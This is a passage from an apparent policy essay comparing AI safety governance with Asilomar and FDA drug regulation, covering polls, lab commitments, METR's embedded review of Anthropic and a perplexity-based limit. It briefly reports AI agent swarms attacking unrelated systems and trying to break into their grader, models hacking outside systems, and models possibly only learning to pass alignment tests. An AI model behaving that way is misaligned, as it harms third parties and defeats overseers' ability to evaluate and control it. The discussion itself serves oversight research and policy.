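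In a 2008 essay quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, Berg wrote that a conference like Asilomar on more contentious subjects would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 included more social scientists, policymakers and people from the Global South, and covered a much wider range of subjects. It ended without a joint statement, as Bossu (2025) notes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. An AI safety body that admitted everyone with a claim to be heard and required them all to agree could face similar trouble unless its members voted on narrow questions.

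The NIH also funded thousands of American biologists, so it could make them follow its guidelines as a condition of their grants, without any new law. Frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers, who have not asked for such conditions. The nearest equivalent to the NIH may be the companies that sell developers chips and computing power. They could refuse to supply a lab that ignored a safety body, much as the enzyme supplier attached terms to its shipments in 1974. But these companies profit when the labs grow, so a government would probably have to require them to refuse.

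## Pharmaceutical oversight: proof before sale and boards that can stop a trial

The US government controls drug companies by requiring permission to sell, since they do not depend on government grants the way many biologists do. Under *premarket approval*, the developer bears the burden of proof and must show the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

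### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as a tablet. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

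The company had broken no safety law because none existed. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. But a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. A drug could therefore go on sale because the agency was too overworked to review it in time.

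The second disaster mostly happened abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was largely anecdotal. Researchers in Germany and Australia later linked it to severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off the US market, but controls on testing failed. About 20,000 Americans had already taken it in a loosely supervised trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and the FDA tied 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug.

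Under the 1962 amendments, a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The amendments also required proof that a drug worked and informed consent from people in trials. They gave the FDA the power to change or halt a trial at any point.

Critics doubt that thalidomide justified the 1962 rules, since Kelsey had kept the drug off the market under the old law. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours limited government, quotes two drug researchers who thought the new rules would not have blocked it. In their view, delay saved American babies by giving doctors elsewhere time to notice the harm. A regulator could not learn about extinction by waiting for it to happen in another country first.

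### Who can stop a drug

| Stage | Who reviews it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during human trials | FDA | Halt or change the trial |
| Before and during human trials | Ethics committee | Refuse or end the trial at its site |
| During some trials | Data monitoring board | Advise the company to change or stop the trial |
| Before sale, for some drugs | Advisory committee | Vote on advice to the FDA |
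| Before sale | FDA | Refuse approval |
| After sale | FDA | Require warnings or seek withdrawal |

A drug needs the agreement of both the FDA and the ethics committees, so the system as a whole resembles consensus to proceed. But the bodies decide different questions, since an ethics committee judges whether a trial's risks are as small as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits, while the FDA judges whether the results justify sale. Similarly, an AI developer could need permission from one body to train a model and from another to release it, with each body deciding by majority.

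### How a monitoring board works

In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug and who is getting a placebo. This prevents bias, but the people running the trial may not notice that the drug is killing patients. A *data monitoring board* is a small panel of outside experts who can see each group's results during the trial. An advisory group to the NIH recommended such boards in 1967 because people closely involved in a trial might not judge its early results objectively, according to the FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001).

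A board may have as few as three members, usually doctors and at least one statistician. The chair should be able to guide members towards consensus. The FDA's newer draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), recommends that members have no continuing financial ties to the company or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. It also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment.

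The board and the company agree on a written charter before anyone analyses early results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the board will look at the data and what would justify stopping the trial. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a single check has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, five evenly spaced checks have about a 14% chance of finding one. Boards therefore require stronger evidence at each check than they would if they checked only once. They usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

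The company does not see these early results because it might change the trial in response, and doctors who learned which treatment was ahead might recruit different patients.

The Women's Health Initiative, funded by the NIH, tested combined hormone therapy on more than 16,000 American women after menopause, with special checks for breast cancer. The trial was due to last about eight and a half years, but in 2002, after the women had been followed for an average of just over five, the number of breast cancers crossed the limit set in advance. The board concluded that the overall risks exceeded the benefits and recommended stopping the trial, and the NIH stopped it. The therapy was causing about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, an increase too small for any individual doctor to notice.

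A monitoring board can only advise the company running the trial, and that company also appoints the board. US rules require such a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Companies take the board's advice seriously partly because the FDA itself can halt the trial.

As in drug trials, AI developers could let an outside board hold results that they cannot see. The board would test the model at fixed points during training, against limits agreed beforehand, and keep the tests secret so that the lab could not train the model to pass them. But the lab would still watch its model throughout training, so the board would know more than the lab only about its own tests. The board would also need the power to stop the run, since AI has no equivalent of the FDA to back up its advice.

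### Expert votes that the regulator can overrule

When a decision on a drug is difficult, the FDA can first consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which may also include representatives of patients or industry. The members usually meet in public and vote, and the majority's view becomes the recommendation. This is the closest the drug system comes to a collective expert judgement, but the FDA does not have to follow it.

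Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action eventually matched 88% of the votes they could compare. For new drugs, the agency departed from its advisers mainly by approving what they had opposed:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
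|---|---|---|
| In favour | 85% | 97% |
| Against | 12% | 33% |

The FDA approved these drugs a median of almost two years after the negative vote, so new evidence may have justified many of the approvals. But the agency rarely asked the committee to review that evidence. Six drugs did return to the committee after a negative vote, won a second vote and reached the market. For those six, the first vote delayed approval until the developer had a better case, which is how a safety body's refusals should work.

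The committees may have less influence than their agreement with the FDA suggests. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may predict what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also chooses when to consult the committees. It held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021, the year it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a nearly unanimous committee vote against it. A developer or government that could decide when to consult an AI safety body could weaken that body in the same way.

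Members' financial ties seem to matter most when they are to a single company. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to support its drug than members with no ties, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so this does not prove that money changed anyone's vote.

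*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. A consensus rule would have prevented that recommendation. Even good experts also depend on honest data from the developer. Six days after the peptide recommendation, another committee found that Capricor had not proved the benefits of a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA rejected the therapy in November and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

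### The cost of waiting for proof

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), he found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on earlier trends, predicted that the number would have stayed at about 41 without the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost equaled a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

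It is somewhat uncertain how much of the decline the law caused, because new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's model, fitted to only 15 years of data, treats that earlier fall as a temporary dip. A comparison with Britain supports him, since the United States went from introducing slightly more new drugs than Britain to introducing about half as many. But the tax figure leaves out any effect on drug safety, and safety would be the main reason for regulating AI.

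*Quotations*, a collection of economists' criticisms of the FDA, includes Dale Gieringer's 1985 estimate that the agency's delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that its stricter rules, compared with those of other countries, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The harm could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 24 times the benefit. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) adds that people turn to unregulated and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait for approved ones. AI users could similarly switch to unapproved models from abroad.

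How strict a regulator should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what chance would do the least harm. On a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, they rated the side effects of an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient and pancreatic cancer at 0.71. Patients with this cancer therefore lose about ten times as much when a regulator rejects an effective drug as when it approves an ineffective one, and the best threshold for them is 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which they rated at 0.05, it is 1.2%. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), reaches similar results.

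Their trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the two standards compare as follows:

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that an effective drug fails | Expected loss per 1,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19% | 69 |
| 27.9% | 1.2% | 14 |

A loss of 1 is as bad as one death. The loss in the first row is the sum of ½ × 0.025 × 0.07 and ½ × 0.191 × 0.71, or 0.069 per patient. The stricter standard prevents most bad approvals, but it makes the loss to dying patients about five times as large.

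AI, by contrast, calls for a stricter standard, because extinction would take at least about 130 times as many lives as a year's delay. If the evidence were as good as this trial's and half of all models were dangerous, the best standard would pass only about 0.09% of dangerous models, but it would also refuse 62% of safe ones. Four times as much evidence would cut those refusals to about 2%, so a regulator could keep a strict standard and refuse fewer safe models by paying for better tests. But today's AI tests provide much weaker evidence than a drug trial.

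### When the first trial could harm everyone

Drug regulation works by testing a drug on a few people before many take it. The first human trial may involve a few dozen consenting volunteers, and if the drug harms them, nobody else needs to take it. But an AI system that escaped human control during training or internal use could harm everyone, so approval before sale would come too late. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem when thalidomide harmed American babies during testing, and it extended the FDA's control from sales to trials. An AI regulator would have to start even earlier, by licensing large training runs and the internal use of new models.

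AI models would also be harder to recall than drugs. In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of Massengill's elixir, but nobody can reliably recall an AI model once people have copied its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless recommends "earnest consideration" of an approval system for frontier AI, once governments have taken several preparatory steps.

The drug system doesn't support the case for a body of rival labs that decides by consensus. Pfizer has no vote on Merck's drugs, and monitoring boards are supposed to exclude people with financial ties to a direct competitor. A government agency makes the final decision, but it has weaknesses too. In December 2026 the FDA was again under an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). It also had more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of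 staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

Before 1962, a staff shortage could have let dangerous drugs onto the market by default. Now it is more likely to delay good ones. Legislators can set deadlines to speed up reviews, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that they should focus on the quality of reviews and pay for enough staff. An AI regulator would also need enough money for staff, and a rule that a missed deadline never counts as approval.

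## What the public and AI researchers say about who should decide

A developer that wanted permission to risk everyone's lives would first need to know what people think, and the best available evidence is opinion polls, most of them American. YouGov polls in 2023 found that 82% of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and that 78% supported a "global watchdog". In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) cites these figures as evidence that the British and American public would back strict international controls. Control AI, the campaign group Miotti works for, published some of the polls, and the AI Policy Institute, which studies American opinion, published the others.

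### Whom people trust

In late September 2026, 74% of 1,202 American adults surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 82%, because the questions were different. Repeated surveys are a better guide to change. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in how businesses use AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Among all adults, the share was 27%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

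The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters whether AI companies or the federal government should write the companies' safety standards and judge whether they are met. Sixty-two percent chose the federal government, and 24% chose the companies.

People agree much less about who should be in charge instead. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the FDA with 33%. An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21%, the same as AI companies.

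A global watchdog is much less popular when people have to rank it against other bodies than when a pollster asks about it alone. Its popularity may also depend on what it is called. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, "international scientific organizations" were the top choice to decide how advanced AI develops.

The public has little confidence in governments either. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, cites a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of adults trusted neither main party to handle AI well. So a clear majority wants someone other than the companies to have control, but no particular candidate has majority support. Independent experts come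 closest to a majority, but they would need legal powers that only governments can give them.

### Pausing, slowing and outside approval

Poll results on stopping AI development vary widely depending on the choices offered. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 that autumn. The first two rows of the table show their results, followed by results for two questions from the AI Policy Institute and one from Quinnipiac.

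| Date | What people could choose | Chose it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% | Oppose the pause, 16% |
| September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% | Develop it at the normal or fastest pace, 16% |
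| June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| June 2026 | The same ban | 21% | Mandatory safeguards, 66% |
| September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Slow down, 47% |

Both June results come from the same voters and the same description of the ban, but support fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative included safeguards. Many people who support a pause may therefore be objecting to having no rules. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise says that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

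A proposal in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set rules. More than two-thirds of likely voters supported the plan in a September 2026 poll by the firm Data for Progress, according to Common Dreams. This support is harder to interpret because the plan combines several measures, and some voters may have wanted the regulator more than the ban.

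Support for outside approval is more consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% wanted companies to have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. In Quinnipiac's, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Among the institute's voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which is the most relevant result for dangers that arise before release. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, but the majority is very large.

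On this evidence, most Americans want developers to bear the burden of proof. But none of these questions was about how many members of a safety body should have to approve a project, so the answers do not directly support a consensus rule.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, but few of them answer surveys. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

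AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the survey's response rate as 15%. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the estimates are too high. There is at least one sign of this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that it worked hard to reduce this kind of bias.

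A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk did not feature prominently in the answers, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4%. Researchers can also worry most about misinformation or surveillance and still put the risk of extinction at 5%.

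Researchers' estimates may depend on what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, though only about 10% of the 1,090 experts invited responded. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people study AI safety because they already find the danger plausible. At the other extreme, the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event. These people had chosen to attend, so the figure is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

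Researchers in the 2023 survey were also divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. *Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed in July 2026, is more recent evidence, but the signers chose to take part, so they may not represent their colleagues. The surveys came before the advances and security incidents of 2026, which could have moved researchers' estimates in either direction.

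### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed giving scientists and the public a say in whether superintelligence is developed. It calls for a ban on development until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

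The statement comes close to requiring a whole society's consensus to proceed. The ban stays if scientists are divided, or if they agree but the public still refuses. The statement names nobody to certify scientific agreement or public support.

A survey could not easily certify scientific consensus. If 15% of researchers responded, as in 2023, and nine in ten of them thought a project safe, they would make up only 13.5% of those invited, and the 85% who did not respond might disagree. The result would also depend on who counted as a scientist. Excluding lab employees would remove many of the people who know the systems best, while including them would count the views of people whose income depends on the answer. Safety specialists might be more worried than other researchers, inside or outside the labs.

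A standing panel could instead examine the evidence for each project, as the FDA's advisory committees do for drugs. The panel would itself be a safety body, and it would need a voting rule, because "broad" consensus could mean 70% or 95%.

The scientific condition could be met. Biologists changed their minds about recombinant DNA within a few years of the Asilomar conference, once they had evidence. But half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk from AI at 5% or more, so they were far from agreeing that superintelligence would be safe. Scientists would also have to agree before anyone had built superintelligence, relying on theory and tests of weaker systems.

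Public support would be easier to measure, and the institute's own poll suggests an upper limit of 70%, because 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them changed their minds, the condition could be met if "strong" buy-in meant two-thirds of the public, but not if it meant three-quarters. The poll covered only Americans, while the risk falls on everyone.

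Both conditions apply only to superintelligence, so a developer could keep building systems that it considered slightly less capable. Someone would have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, and a mistake could make the rest of the rule useless.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The institute that organised the statement also commissioned a poll that supported its main demand, which is a reason for caution, but researchers outside campaign groups have also found majorities for stricter control. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate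 AI.

Question wording affects poll results even when the sponsor isn't campaigning on the issue. A YouGov poll in March 2025 found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the increase may reflect a real change in opinion, because Quinnipiac polled after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But a threat to survival is less definite than the end of the human race, so more people would probably express concern about it in any year.

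Polls can also miss conflicts between things people want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of respondents said staying ahead of China in AI was important, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. An earlier Fox News poll made voters choose, and eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). But "careful" development is easy to support, and voters might have answered differently if the question had specified how much of its lead the US would lose.

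Many respondents also know little about the subject. The full results of the Future of Life Institute's poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that fewer than half correctly judged whether AI can already deceive people. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. This gap may not mean that people become more cautious as they learn more, because the test partly measured belief in the danger. It counted it as correct to say that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

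In the same poll, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both, though the two positions contradict each other.

During 2026, the importance Americans placed on AI changed more than their opinions about it. The share who thought AI was developing too quickly was 63% in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in the September poll that Labow describes. But the share who named AI among the five issues for the president and Congress to focus on tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. Even so, 61% named inflation and the cost of living. A politician who ignored majority opinion on AI might therefore lose few votes, which is one reason to doubt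 that ordinary elections can authorise the risk.

Approving a policy is also different from consenting to a risk. Someone can support independent safety standards without accepting a 10% chance of dying if the standards fail. To ask for consent, pollsters would have to tell people the risk, the expected benefits and who would receive them, and what would happen if people refused. Many people might accept some risk on those terms. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

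Polls can show that the public has not consented to the risks of AI. Among frequent AI users, 62% told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation, which suggests that using AI does not mean accepting its risks. Most people also say that nobody should build superhuman AI before it is proven safe, so a developer that believes its work could cause extinction cannot reasonably assume it has their permission.

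A citizens' assembly could come closer to informed consent. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, who then question experts and discuss the evidence, often for several days, before they vote. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered recombinant DNA research in a similar way, although the city appointed its members. An assembly on AI could decide how much risk is acceptable and what a developer must prove, and leave technical judgements about each model to a safety body. Its members would still be a small sample, so the public would have to trust both the lottery and whoever chose the experts.

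## How far AI developers have bound themselves so far

Polls can show that the public has not agreed to a risk, but they don't bind companies. Frontier developers wrote most of the rules that restrain them. Whether such a rule is binding depends on who judges compliance, who can stop a violation before it happens, what happens after one, and whether the developer can rewrite the rule.

The promises AI developers made before 2025 mostly left decisions about safety to the companies themselves. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, but OpenAI alone would decide whether a project qualified. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. That month four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which shares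 safety research and has no power over its members. Anthropic and OpenAI then published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each lab will need before going further. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they set themselves. Several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their frameworks, and others loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

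OpenAI's current principles are just as easy to change. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that democratic processes should decide key questions about AI, "not just" the labs. He also expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. But the last of the five principles is adaptability, which lets OpenAI revise all of them. OpenAI promises only to be open about when, how and why it does so.

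### Promises to be watched

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing could not commit their companies to anything, but a chief executive like Amodei can. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

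He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, promising to let outsiders monitor its pace, and made slowing down depend largely on others. The second needs the other labs, and help from governments because competition law may be an obstacle. The third needs both the US and Chinese governments, and by November Amodei could point to White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

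On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company training and deploying frontier models is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
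- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The Accord's main merit is that it covers companies whose leaders rarely speak of extinction, such as Meta. It also commits the signatories to meet regularly and set standards. But only the third layer comes from outside the company, and the auditor cannot stop anything. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", whereas the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as complete (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

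Basu also notes that, on the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have listened to those warnings, but as part of OpenAI's board it would still have had a duty to the company.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, involved several governments but fewer of the leading labs. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

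### What METR found inside Anthropic

All these plans rely on outside evaluators, and the best evidence of what evaluators can do comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, studied Anthropic from the inside. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

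METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It compared how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These estimates are rough. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research.

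METR had better evidence than the index, but the public cannot see most of it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but readers could not tell if a company gave the same reason to hide something embarrassing.

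METR did keep some protection against misleading redactions. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot assess the redacted evidence themselves. This matters because METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

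Even so, the public learned something from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

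The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold.

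Unlike most of the auditors in Gujarat, METR has criticised a company that gives it access. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

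Giving reviewers more access can limit what they publish, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal report. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR gets far more access and Anthropic has given up its veto, but there is also far more that Anthropic wants to keep secret. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in November and also kept the right to redact confidential information, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

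Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors also keep secrets, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change course, and METR does not. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that at least some officials could read the full assessment.

Even a regulator with the full text would struggle to check a model's safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was moving by comparing scores over time, but it has no comparable measure of how safely the company was moving.

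### A speed limit based on predicting text

Measuring a single number would leave less to an evaluator's judgement. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Under his proposal, no lab would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. In a September post covered by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026), he had said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime. Pachocki acknowledges in an extract in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

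Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th piece that actually came next, its average loss over *N* pieces is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where the sum runs over all *N* pieces. Its *perplexity* is e raised to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lower figures mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a floor under the loss.

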